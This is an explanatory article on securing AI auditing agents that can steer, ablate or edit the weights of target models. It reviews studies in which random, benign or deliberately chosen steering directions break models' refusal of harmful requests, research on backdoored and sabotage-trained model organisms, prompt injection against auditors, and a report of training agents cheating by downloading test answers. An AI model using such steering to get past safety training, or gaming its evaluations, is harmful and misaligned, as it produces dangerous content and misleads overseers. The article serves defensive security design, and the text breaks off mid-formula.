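# Access controls and sandboxing for AI agents that can steer and ablate models

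## Steering, ablation and what permission to use them involves

An auditing agent is an AI system that autonomously investigates another AI model, the target model, using software tools. Developers run such audits because a language model can have tendencies that do not show up in ordinary use. It may flatter its users, favour one government, or carry a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers have given part of this work to agents, and some of those agents have tools that let them do more than question the target. They can read the numbers the target computes while producing an answer, change those numbers mid-computation, or rewrite the target's stored parameters (its weights).

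Security engineers have long handled powers like these by working out which operations the job needs, granting only those, and assuming that someone will eventually misuse a permission or be tricked into giving it up. Applying this routine to an auditing agent takes some care, because the powers are unfamiliar and a dangerous one can differ very little from a harmless one.

### What an auditing agent does

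*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for auditing methods, is a typical example. It uses copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta publishes, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny having it. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 has to identify the behaviour. By default, the agent can set the trained model's standing instructions, send it messages and carry on a conversation, as a person could at a chat window. After generating 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent submits ten guesses, which another language model compares with the actual behaviour.

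The experimenters add further tools to this, one at a time. Some only read the target's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, breaks that activity into features that people can often interpret. Another tool changes the activity by adding a chosen vector at layer 40. For each question, it returns the target's normal answer and the answer the target gives with the vector added.

An auditor needs a tool that can change a model's internal activity because reading that activity does not show whether a feature causes a behaviour, or how much of the behaviour depends on it. A feature that is active whenever the model flatters someone may produce the flattery or merely accompany it, and the auditor can test this by changing the feature and observing the result. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that a direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour,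 and necessary if removing it eliminates the behaviour. The experimenters removed a fitted direction from a model's internal activity at all 80 layers and, as a control, removed a random direction in the same way. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one run and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour persisted. Removing the fitted direction suppressed most of the behaviour, though nine instances survived in one run and five in the other.

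*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) instead shifts a concept inside the model and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Some auditors use steering to get the target model to disclose information. Results depend heavily on the tool, but in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) an improved honesty vector raised the agent's discovery rate on two groups of AuditBench models from 0.42–0.44 without steering to about 0.83–0.91. There is therefore a real case for granting write access (permission to change activations or weights, rather than only read them).

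### Steering and ablation in numbers

A typical language model is a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds its own contribution. The numbers the model computes internally while processing an input are its activations, and h denotes the vector of activations at some point in the stream. Some directions in the space of these vectors are associated with recognisable properties of the model's behaviour. The common way to estimate such a direction is to take the average activations over examples that show the property and subtract the average over examples that do not.

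Steering adds a multiple of such a direction v to the activations during a run:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A real h has thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 2, then h' = (3, 4) + (2, 0) = (5, 4). Steering has increased whatever the first coordinate represents and left the second coordinate unchanged.

Ablation removes a component from the computation. For a direction v of length one the formula is

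h' = h − v(v·h)

The product v·h measures how much of v is in h. Here it is 1×3 + 0×4 = 3, so h' = (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4). The formula works only if v has length 1. With v = (2, 0), it would give (−9, 4), which pushes the model hard in the opposite direction instead of removing v.

Ablation removes however much of the direction is present in an activation, and that amount varies from input to input. Steering with a fixed α adds the same amount every time. For this h, steering with α = −3 gives the same result as ablation, (0, 4). On h = (1, 4), ablation again gives (0, 4), but steering with α = −3 overshoots to (−2, 4).

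Rules for a steering tool can cap α and restrict the tool to a single layer. Ablation has no strength to cap, and ablating at one layer achieves little because later layers can write the component back in, which is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* ablated at all 80 layers. A tool restricted to one layer can therefore steer but cannot properly ablate. Permitting only directions that look harmless is not enough to prevent harmful output, since *The Rogue Scalpel*, a study of steering, obtained it with random and benign directions.

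### One save away from permanent

During a run, steering and ablation usually work through a hook, which is code attached to a layer that reads or replaces the layer's output. Removing the hook restores the original model. The same ablation can also be done without a hook, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows in a three-line derivation.

Suppose a layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying some input t by a matrix W:

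x_post = x_pre + Wt

Now ablate v from the result. Writing vᵀ for v laid out as a row, so that vᵀx is the same number as v·x, this gives

x'_post = x_pre + Wt − vvᵀx_pre − vvᵀWt

If every earlier write to the stream was followed by the same ablation, x_pre contains nothing along v, and the third term is zero. What remains is

x'_post = x_pre + (I − vvᵀ)Wt

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The right-hand side is what an unhooked model would compute if its matrix were (I − vvᵀ)W instead of W.

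Let x_pre be zero, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let t = (1, 1). Then Wt = (3, 4), the h in the earlier example. With v = (1, 0), the matrix I − vvᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and multiplying W on the left by this matrix replaces W's first row with zeros. The edited W turns t into (0, 4), the same vector that the run-time ablation produced.

The weight edit is equivalent to run-time ablation only if it covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists these for a standard transformer: the output matrices of each layer's attention and MLP parts, the embedding matrix and the positional embedding matrix. Any constant terms that a layer adds need the same treatment. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses the two forms interchangeably, calling them "mathematically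 identical in effect", but adds that they correspond to different threat models, one involving run-time hooks and the other persistent changes to weights.

An agent may be allowed to overwrite matrices in a loaded copy of a model for one session. When the session ends, the copy disappears and the original file is unchanged. The agent needs only the additional ability to save that copy to make a persistent edit, a change that outlasts the session. Steering can also become a persistent edit, because adding the same αv at every token is equivalent to giving the layer a new constant term, which can be saved with the model.

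The edited file doesn't contain enough information to undo the edit. In the example, the first row of W becomes zeros whatever values it held before. Restoring the original weights requires a separate copy, stored where the agent cannot write.

Permanent edits also have legitimate uses. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, use one to remove backdoors from language models, so that the repaired model needs no special code when it runs. They found that the backdoor direction overlapped substantially with the directions that govern refusal of harmful requests, and that simply removing it made the model respond harmfully more often. Their method therefore removes only the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the refusal directions, then corrects the drift that earlier edits cause in later layers. By their own measurements, in a preprint still under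 review, it had the lowest average attack success rate among the defences they compared, and a rate of zero on attacks that insert malicious code. An agent that checked only whether the backdoor was gone would also have accepted the simpler edit, and would have saved a less safe model than the one it started with.

### Four levels of access

The operations described so far fall into four levels, and each exposes something that the level before it does not.

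| Level | What the agent can do | What this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Send inputs and read answers | Whatever the model will say of its own accord or under clever questioning |
| Reading activations | Record internal numbers during a run | The model's inner workings, in bulk; on a shared copy, possibly traces of other users' inputs |
| Changing activations for one run | Steer or ablate through a hook | Answers the model would otherwise withhold; on a shared copy, other users' answers |
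| Changing stored weights | Edit or retrain the model and save the result | Everyone who later uses the saved file, and the weights themselves if the agent handles the files |

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 entries wide, so each token of text corresponds to about 655,000 activations. At two bytes each, these take up about 1.3 megabytes, while the token itself is a few characters long. An agent that is allowed to export activations in bulk therefore needs far more outgoing bandwidth than one that only chats, and it could use that bandwidth to send out other data.

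Writers on AI auditing usually divide access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines three levels, each including the one before: black-box access (inputs and outputs), gray-box access (a partial view, such as sampling probabilities or some activations) and white-box access (full activations, weights and architecture). A separate "outside-the-box" category covers training data, documents and custom fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), gray-box access already includes fine-tuning on custom data. Both schemes sort access by how much of the model an outside auditor can get at. This suits a human evaluator who needs enough evidence to reach a verdict, but it is less helpful for deciding what an agent may do, because reading an activation and overwriting it fall at the same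 level. Fine-tuning, which changes weights, is at the middle level in one scheme and outside the levels in the other.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes systems in which a file's owner decides separately who may read it, write to it or run it as a program. The four levels separate permissions for a model in the same way. How well they stay separate in practice depends on the form of the tools. A general programming environment tends to merge the upper levels, because code that can attach a hook can usually also overwrite a matrix and write a file. A fixed list of functions can keep them separate. Seer, a toolkit for such agents, supports either arrangement.

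### Three hazards

The most immediate hazard is harmful output, because a steered or ablated target may write things that its training would normally prevent. According to *When AI Snitches*, a second-hand summary of work at Anthropic by the software vendor Maxim AI, an investigator agent found a feature for misinformation in Claude Opus 4 and used it to obtain fake news articles that the model would otherwise have refused to write. This was a useful finding for the audit, but it also left fake news articles stored on disk.

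Weight exfiltration means copying a model's weights out of the environment meant to hold them. Whoever has the copy can run it without the developer's monitoring and make any permanent edit. The remaining hazard is affecting a deployed model, one that serves real users. This can happen when a saved edit reaches production, or through co-tenancy, where several users' jobs run on the same loaded copy and one user's hook changes another user's answer.

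Saltzer and Schroeder sort security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. Stealing weights is unauthorised release. Altering a deployed model is unauthorised modification, and also denial of use if the alteration makes its output incoherent. Harmful output fits none of the three categories. The agent in the misinformation example had permission for every step it took, and the danger was in the text the model produced. Tighter permissions on the model will not remove that danger if the audit requires steering, but operators can control where the text goes and who reads it.

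### An agent that errs, and an agent that someone misleads

An agent can cause these hazards through its own failings, and simple error is fairly common. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's automated audit on five models, two benign and three trained to sabotage work at the company without being taught to hide it. The auditing agent's report and scores exposed one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but that evidence got lost in the summary of about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An agent that can lose evidence this important should not be the only judge of whether an edited model is fit to save.

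Misbehaviour is rarer, but researchers have observed it in agents with this sort of access. In August 2026 Anthropic described agents that train other models to correct failures such as deception and sycophancy, in some cases steering the model to generate better training examples. A monitor reviewed about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. One known method was to download the test answers from a remote server. The monitor was itself a Claude model, and it relied on the agents' tendency to reveal such plans in their written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but does not assume that future models will be as easy to monitor.

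An agent can also do damage because of something it read. In a prompt injection, text that the agent should treat as material to work on contains instructions, and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the problem may never go away, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data and treats everything it receives as text to continue. He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into using them. He advises assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent has, and putting the limits in ordinary software that does not depend on a language model's judgement.

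Auditing agents are vulnerable to manipulation because the target model writes much of what they read. The target may have been trained to deceive, and steering can make its output stranger. David C approvingly quotes a rule from an online exchange that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule would prevent automated auditing with steering, since the agent must read the target's answers to choose its next step and the target has no right to steer anything. A workable version would let the agent keep the privileges whose effects end with the run. A separate program that never takes instructions from the target's text would save files, use passwords and contact other machines.

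### The vocabulary of access control

That division follows the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as giving every program and user "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies to well-behaved agents as much as to hostile ones. It also makes a tool's usefulness relevant to security, since an agent shouldn't have access to tools it doesn't need. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could predict how a model's behaviour would change under edits to its prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that just read the transcript. Access to activations therefore adds risk without benefit for that task, but an audit that needs to establish causes has a benefit to weigh against the risk.

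The permission scope states exactly which operations, models, limits and period the agent's authorisation covers. It is usually an allowlist, which names what is permitted and blocks everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder give a good reason to avoid using a list of prohibitions instead. A mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. An allowlist for an auditing agent might name two target models, a steering function with a maximum α, and no network addresses.

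A credential is whatever a system accepts as proof of authority, such as a password or an access key. The system grants access to anyone who presents the credential, whatever they intend to do. If an agent can read the key to the server where the weights are stored, it has access to the weights, even if its instructions forbid it to go there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that written instructions guide a model but do not enforce anything, and that later text can override them. For the most consequential operations, a system can require two credentials held by different parties. For example, saving an edit could require both the agent's request and a person's approval.

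A sandbox is a computing environment that restricts what the code inside it can read, change or contact. Pirch and colleagues, who studied four general-purpose assistants rather than auditing agents, write that a sandbox typically provides a limited view of the file system, limited network access, and only those credentials that someone has expressly granted. They add that a sandbox works only if every relevant effect passes through it. Saltzer and Schroeder's earlier principle of complete mediation similarly requires the system to check every access to every object. IronClaw, one of the four assistants, does not fully meet this condition, because it confines the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through a separate server. NemoClaw, another of the four, avoids most of this problem by running the entire agent inside the sandbox.

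Sandboxing the agent may not be enough when it can steer a model. A large target model normally runs on its own hardware, and the agent sends it requests from somewhere else. An engineer can lock the agent in a container that can reach only the model's server. But if that server accepts arbitrary hook code, the code runs outside the sandbox, next to the weights and perhaps other people's jobs. Either the server must check each intervention or the sandbox must enclose the server as well.

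## AuditBench: how much auditing agents gain from steering

Securing a steering tool takes engineering work and still leaves some risk, so an operator needs to know how much steering improves an agent's audits. Researchers can measure this by repeating the same audit with and without the tool and counting the successes, because an agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. This would be harder with human auditors, who are scarce, vary in skill, and can attempt each exercise only once because afterwards they know the answer.

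In 2025, Anthropic tested an auditing agent on a model that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. They had earlier given teams of people the same challenge. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Working alone under realistic conditions, it found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

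Both figures may be too high, since the researchers had used the same exercise to develop the agent. They describe interpretability tools, along with a search of the training data, as key to winning, but "interpretability tools" can include tools that read activations as well as tools that change them, so the result doesn't show how much steering helped. The rise from 13% to 42% came from running more agents, without giving any of them extra permissions. An operator who does the same has to secure many more agents with each permission.

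### What AuditBench measured

AuditBench measures how much individual tools help auditing agents. Its 56 target models combine 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of training the model not to confess them. To instil a behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on conversations that display it or on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. To prevent confessions, they either trained the model to imitate answers that don't confess (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or used a method called KTO, which also treats confessions as examples to avoid. Models trained on conversations were harder to audit than models trained on documents, and KTO made both kinds harder still.

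The agent audited each model 16 times in each of 13 tool configurations: ordinary chat alone, and ordinary chat with one of 12 additions. This made 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in all. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. This standard is lenient because nine guesses can be wrong, and in a real audit somebody would have to check all ten.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% with ordinary chat in the March 2026 post that announced the benchmark, and 35.5% in their paper. The paper says they retrained the KTO models and repeated every experiment after an error in those models' training data, which probably explains the difference. The paper's figures for the main configurations are as follows.

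| Tool added to ordinary chat | Changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside any chat. In user sampling, the target writes the user's message instead of the assistant's, and in prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the target's answer. These techniques need more control over the input than a chat window offers, but they do not edit the activations. "Scaffolded" means that a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the tool returns all the answers together. On their own, the techniques did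 not improve the success rate. The agent often failed to use them, and it never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, helped most on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with SFT, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with SFT, they changed the average by less than one percentage point. On KTO models, the tools' average success rate was lower than that of ordinary chat, by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones. So the tools helped least on the models that were best at concealment, which are the ones auditors most need help with.

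Even where a white-box tool clearly worked, prompting tended to work better. One group of targets had a bias against AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling.

One of the two steering tools, which uses a vector derived from prefills, did better than the table suggests. It beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, up from 6 in the March post. A tool with no effect would beat chat on about half the behaviours by chance, so the count alone is weak evidence that prefill steering helps in general, although it may be useful for particular behaviours.

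### What the agent could control

The paper's appendix shows that the agent controlled little of the steering. Sheshadri and colleagues computed the vectors themselves, separately for each target model, and fixed the layer. For the honesty vector, they subtracted the activations on a deceptive reply from those on an honest reply to the same prompt. For the prefill vector, they compared openings that tend to draw out confessions with bland ones such as "I'd be happy to help with that." Adding the prefill vector should therefore push the model towards the answers it gives after a revealing prefill, without inserting any text into its reply.

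The researchers tested nine steering strengths between 0 and 2 on 12 of the target models. Stronger steering brought out more evidence of the hidden behaviour but made the answers less coherent. They settled on 0.75 for the honesty vector and 1.25 for the prefill vector. They also tried persona vectors, including a pirate and a cartoon villain, but dropped these because they worked less well.

The agent wrote its messages as in ordinary chat, but it could not choose the steering vector, layer or strength. It also could not turn steering off, because the steering tool replaced the ordinary chat function. The tool cut off each answer at 100 tokens.

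This is about as narrow as write access can be, so the scores measure only the value of a fixed steering function. AuditBench has no configuration that tests whether an agent free to choose its own steering directions, such as one using Seer's notebook, would find better ones than the researchers did or just waste more time.

### False leads

The agent did worse with honesty steering than with no tool. It succeeded in 22.3% of runs, or about 200 of 896, against about 318 with ordinary chat. This was usually because steered models claimed to have faults they did not have. The agent saw the normal answer next to the steered one, noticed the difference, and investigated a problem that did not exist.

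A difference between the two answers is poor evidence that the honesty vector has revealed something, because almost any intervention will produce one, as the random-direction control described earlier showed. The agent also needs to see what an irrelevant vector of similar size does to the same question, which the AuditBench tool did not provide. Letting the agent supply its own random vectors would require wider write access. The server could instead run the comparison automatically and return three answers, which would improve the evidence without expanding the agent's access.

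The tool's presentation of its results may have contributed. It returned a steered answer with every message, so an agent that had learned to distrust those answers still had to read them. Honesty steering would be worth testing as a separate function that the agent can ignore.

### Charging for access

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, made steering optional and limited how often an auditing agent could use it. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment because the patient is young, or choosing a low dose because the patient is Asian. The agent had 15 turns to find the bias in each model. A question to the model used one turn and a request to a white-box tool used two, so an audit could include at most seven such requests.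 A judge model then scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. They studied 163 models and audited each one three times with each set of tools.

Steering improved scores on the race bias and lowered them by 0.21 on the age bias. When a model with the race bias gave a biased answer, its written reasoning mentioned race 79% of the time. For models with the age bias, the reasoning behind biased answers mentioned age only 9% of the time. Steering therefore helped with the bias that was already easiest to find and lowered scores on the hardest one. With only three biases this could be a coincidence, but it resembles the AuditBench result on KTO models.

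The audits of one age-biased model show how steering can mislead the agent. In response to a question about a patient taking valproic acid, the steered model invented a treatment with lithium, which the normal answer never mentioned. The agent decided that the model had a shortcut from bipolar disorder to lithium, and in one audit it used its entire budget on this theory. It never tested the patient's age in any steered audit of that model. Those audits all scored 1.00, while audits without white-box tools averaged 3.11.

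Deducting turns for tool calls did little to control access. Without white-box tools, the agent used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns, so it had plenty left for them. Even so, it called the steering tool in only 25% of audits, against 61% for sparse autoencoder features and 56% for the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations into words. Wang and colleagues deducted the same number of turns for all three, so the deduction cannot explain why the agent preferred the reading tools. A turn budget still stops a confused or manipulated agent from steering a model thousands of times. If the aim is to limit risk, though, it makes sense to deduct more turns for changing activations than for reading them.

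The lithium answer also shows that a limit on requests does not protect the agent from steered text it receives without asking. Each audit began with ten sample answers from the target. The researchers included the white-box output for these without counting it toward the limit, so that the agent could see what the tools offered. The misleading answer was in that output.

### Do weak gains rule out steering?

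A sceptic could argue from these results that the agent should not be able to steer, because the best tools on AuditBench do not modify activations and the principle of least privilege rules out permissions the agent does not need. The failure of activation-reading tools in the test by Karvonen and colleagues also supports this conclusion, although that test concerns a different task and a less dangerous permission.

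An operator deciding whether to grant write access should compare steering with the best tool that doesn't need that access. Scaffolded text completion sets a much higher standard than plain chat. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs may leave traces that are easier to find than those left by faults that arise more diffusely. If so, white-box tools could do worse on real models than on the benchmark.

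The problem may partly be that the researchers built a poor steering tool. On document-trained models, the benchmark's own honesty tool had a discovery rate of only 0.35 to 0.39, while the improved vector in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reached 0.83 to 0.91. That paper attributes the gain both to a different way of applying the vector and to better examples for computing it. A poor score for one vector therefore doesn't show that steering is a poor method.

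However, scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the same two groups of models. The tests were separate and the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a very good steering tool does about as well as a very good prompting tool, at least on the easier half of the benchmark. The two tools might find different behaviours, in which case an agent with both would do better than an agent with only one. AuditBench added tools one at a time, so it did not test this, although the combined test would matter most to an operator.

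AuditBench tests only one kind of audit, in which an agent has to find an unknown behaviour. Trying many varied prompts is a good way to do that. Other audits start with a known concept and check whether a model's decisions depend on it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* covers this second kind, with people rather than an agent doing the steering.

In one experiment, models judged whether loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. The usual black-box test changes the word "male" to "female" in the application and compares the results. The white-box test leaves the applicant's gender unstated and changes the model's internal representation of gender instead:

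h' = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v is the gender vector and v̂ is v scaled to length one. ρ is how far h lies along that direction, relative to an average over neutral texts. Subtracting ρv̂ brings every applicant to the same neutral position along v, and adding λv then moves them all by the same amount. Suppose v = (1, 0) and the neutral average has 1 as its first coordinate. Applicants at (3, 4) and (0, 4) both move to (1, 4) before steering. The experimenters varied λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and fitted a straight line to the model's predictions. The slope of the line is the model's sensitivity to gender.

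For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the stated gender moved the predicted rate of bad credit by 0.69 percentage points. Steering gave a score of 5.11, with men rated as the worse risks. To check this, the experimenters returned to black-box testing and added first names to the applications. Names that belong almost exclusively to one sex produced a gap of 4.26 points, showing that the model did treat men and women differently and that the standard test had largely missed it.

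A black-box test also found the bias eventually, but its result depended on the choice of names. When the experimenters included slightly less one-sided names, the gap fell to 1.26 points, so an auditor without the steering result could easily have picked the wrong names and stopped there. Steering was also the cleaner experiment because it changed the measured influence of the other main variables, such as credit history, by at most 0.01, whereas adding names changed it by up to 0.07.

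The same study's most dramatic figure deserves less weight. In a simulated criminal trial, the conviction rates of Saul-7B, a legal model, differed by about 2.5% when the defendant's dialect changed. Its sensitivity was about 20% when the experimenters steered it towards a Black racial identity, but under 5% with a race vector from another dataset. Stating the defendant's race outright had the opposite effect, with fewer convictions for Black defendants. The two steering vectors agree on the direction of the effect, which is some evidence of bias, but the study has no equivalent of the names test for this task, and the size of the effect is unknown.

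Whether to grant steering should therefore depend on the audit. For an open-ended search, scaffolded prompting is the sensible default, and operators should grant write access only with evidence that it finds something prompting does not. For a question about a named concept, steering can be justified, and the permission can be limited to one vector from an approved list, one layer and a bounded range of strengths. People chose the vectors in all of these experiments, so operators should require separate evidence before letting an agent choose its own.

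## The Rogue Scalpel study: harmful output from steering with random or benign directions

An agent that chooses its own steering directions can accidentally weaken the target's safety training, because a direction often affects more than the concept in its label. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) measured how often a steered model complies with harmful requests when the direction has no evident connection with safety. To prevent this, an operator could restrict the steering directions, strength or layer, or screen the model's output.

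### What the researchers did

The Rogue Scalpel used open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful prompts in ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation.

Some of the steering directions were random, and others were features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that the interpretability company Goodfire had trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the main experiments, the researchers tried 1,000 directions of each kind. They added the vector at a single layer, for every token of the prompt and the answer. The steering strength is the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations at that layer.

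These are large disturbances. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so adding a vector turns the activation by about 27 degrees at strength 0.5 and about 63 degrees at strength 2 (the angle whose tangent is 2).

The researchers used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether each answer was unsafe. They instructed it to ignore disclaimers and to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. They then checked 100 answers it had labelled unsafe against human annotations and found six false alarms. Because the check covered only answers labelled unsafe, it could not show how many harmful answers the judge missed.

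### How often refusal failed

The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, and that SAE features added another 2 to 4 percentage points. The revised abstract, published for the ICLR 2026 conference, gives 1–13% for random steering and calls the harmful potential of SAE features "comparable". It doesn't explain the change. The results depend on the chosen layer, strength and judge, and the ends of a range across models depend on one or two models, so a revision of this size is not very surprising, and the revised figures are the ones to use.

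The revised version of "The Rogue Scalpel" drops the claim that interpretable SAE features are worse than random directions. Its results still mean that permissions cannot rely on a feature's harmless label. On Llama 3.1 8B, 353 of the 1,000 SAE features made the model comply with at least five of the 100 harmful requests, down from 668 in the first version. The most effective feature made it comply with 35. Of 1,000 random directions, 387 reached the same threshold of five on that model, and 313 did on Qwen2.5-7B. The random and SAE tests used different layers and steering strengths, so these counts do not show which kind of direction is more harmful.

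The features that broke refusal had labels such as "brand identity" and "physical positioning". A feature that broke refusal on one request was often barely more likely than average to break it on another, even within the same category. A feature can therefore pass a safety test on 20 harmful requests and still break refusal on the next one.

Results varied considerably between models, layers and strengths. The first version's figure for Llama 3 8B over all 100 requests was 17%, which is above the revised range, so that version's detailed numbers are useful mainly for comparison with one another. On a single request for bomb-making instructions, Falcon3-7B peaked at 4% compliance at strength 1, while Llama 3 8B reached 8% at strength 2. Compliance did not keep rising with strength, because very strong steering made the answers incoherent. Steering Llama 3 8B worked best at layer 15 of 32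 and had much less effect in the late layers.

### A blocklist in practice

Goodfire used a blocklist for its Ember API, which let customers steer models by feature. Before release, it removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and gave safety researchers access to them only on request. It removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

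Korznikov and colleagues then used the public API to steer Llama 3.1 8B with the "brand identity" feature at the default settings. The model produced a statement that it would not write a scam email, followed by a scam email asking for the reader's social security number. For other requests, it presented the harmful content as fiction. The feature had stayed available on the model with the longer blocklist, and its label would have given a reviewer no reason to remove it. Goodfire closed the API in February 2026, according to AI Engineer, but another service that filters features by label would have the same gap.

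A blocklist could instead rely on tests. At the threshold of five requests, it would have to exclude about a third of the sampled features, and the result would hold only for the requests, layer and strength tested. It would also have to cover both signs of each direction. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that a direction that improves safety may increase unsafe behaviour when its sign is reversed. No list of features constrains an agent that can supply its own direction, because the agent doesn't have to use a listed feature.

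Letting an agent choose its own steering vectors is more dangerous when it can also make unlimited calls. The researchers produced vectors that worked across many requests. In the first version of the paper, these vectors raised compliance to an average of about four times the rate for random vectors. On Falcon3-7B, the rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4%. The researchers needed only permission to steer the model and read its answers, not access to its weights.

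### When someone picks the direction on purpose

Steering with random directions shows what an honest but careless agent might cause. In *Breaking Bad*, an audit presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. They used two existing methods to find directions associated with unsafe compliance in eight open-weight models, tuned the steering strength for each model, and gave the steered models 100 harmful prompts. The table shows the share of answers that complied.

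| Model | Universal steering | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (4-bit) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 0% |

The abstract contrasts the highly vulnerable Llama models with GPT-oss-120B, which resisted, but GPT-oss-20B, from the same family, had the highest figure. The zeros for GPT-oss-120B mean that no strength in the ranges searched worked. The model mostly refused at lower strengths and mostly wrote gibberish at higher ones. This is encouraging, but three other models scored 2% or less with one method and 55% or more with the other, so a third method might well work better on GPT-oss-120B.

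The percentages also measure how often the models complied more than how dangerous their answers were. Grok-4 helped write the prompts and classified the answers, and it counted as compliance one answer that responded to a request about counterfeiting with the advice to "use a fake bill". Some of the 91% may be just as useless to a criminal.

Controlling the choice of vector is still worthwhile, because these rates are higher than the 1–13% for random directions. Blocking the known dangerous directions removes the easiest route to very high rates, but an operator needs another way to handle the lower rates that ordinary steering produces.

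### Vectors meant for something else

An auditor would ask for vectors that represent traits such as sycophancy or mundane properties such as output format, not random or hostile vectors. Several studies have tested how vectors like the auditor's affect refusal.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless examples to compute a vector that makes a model answer in JSON, a format for structured data. On Llama-2-7B, the vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. Although it has no obvious connection with refusal, it also raised the share of harmful answers to 400 harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. A second vector, meant to stop the model from refusing harmless requests, raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B.

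The researchers found that steering changed the model's word choices most in the first few tokens of an answer. Models tend to refuse in their opening words, and an answer that opens with a bracket or a cheerful "Sure" has already missed the usual moment to refuse. They also suggest a simple picture of the decision, in which the model computes a score w·h for how harmful a request looks and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Steering changes the score to

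w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

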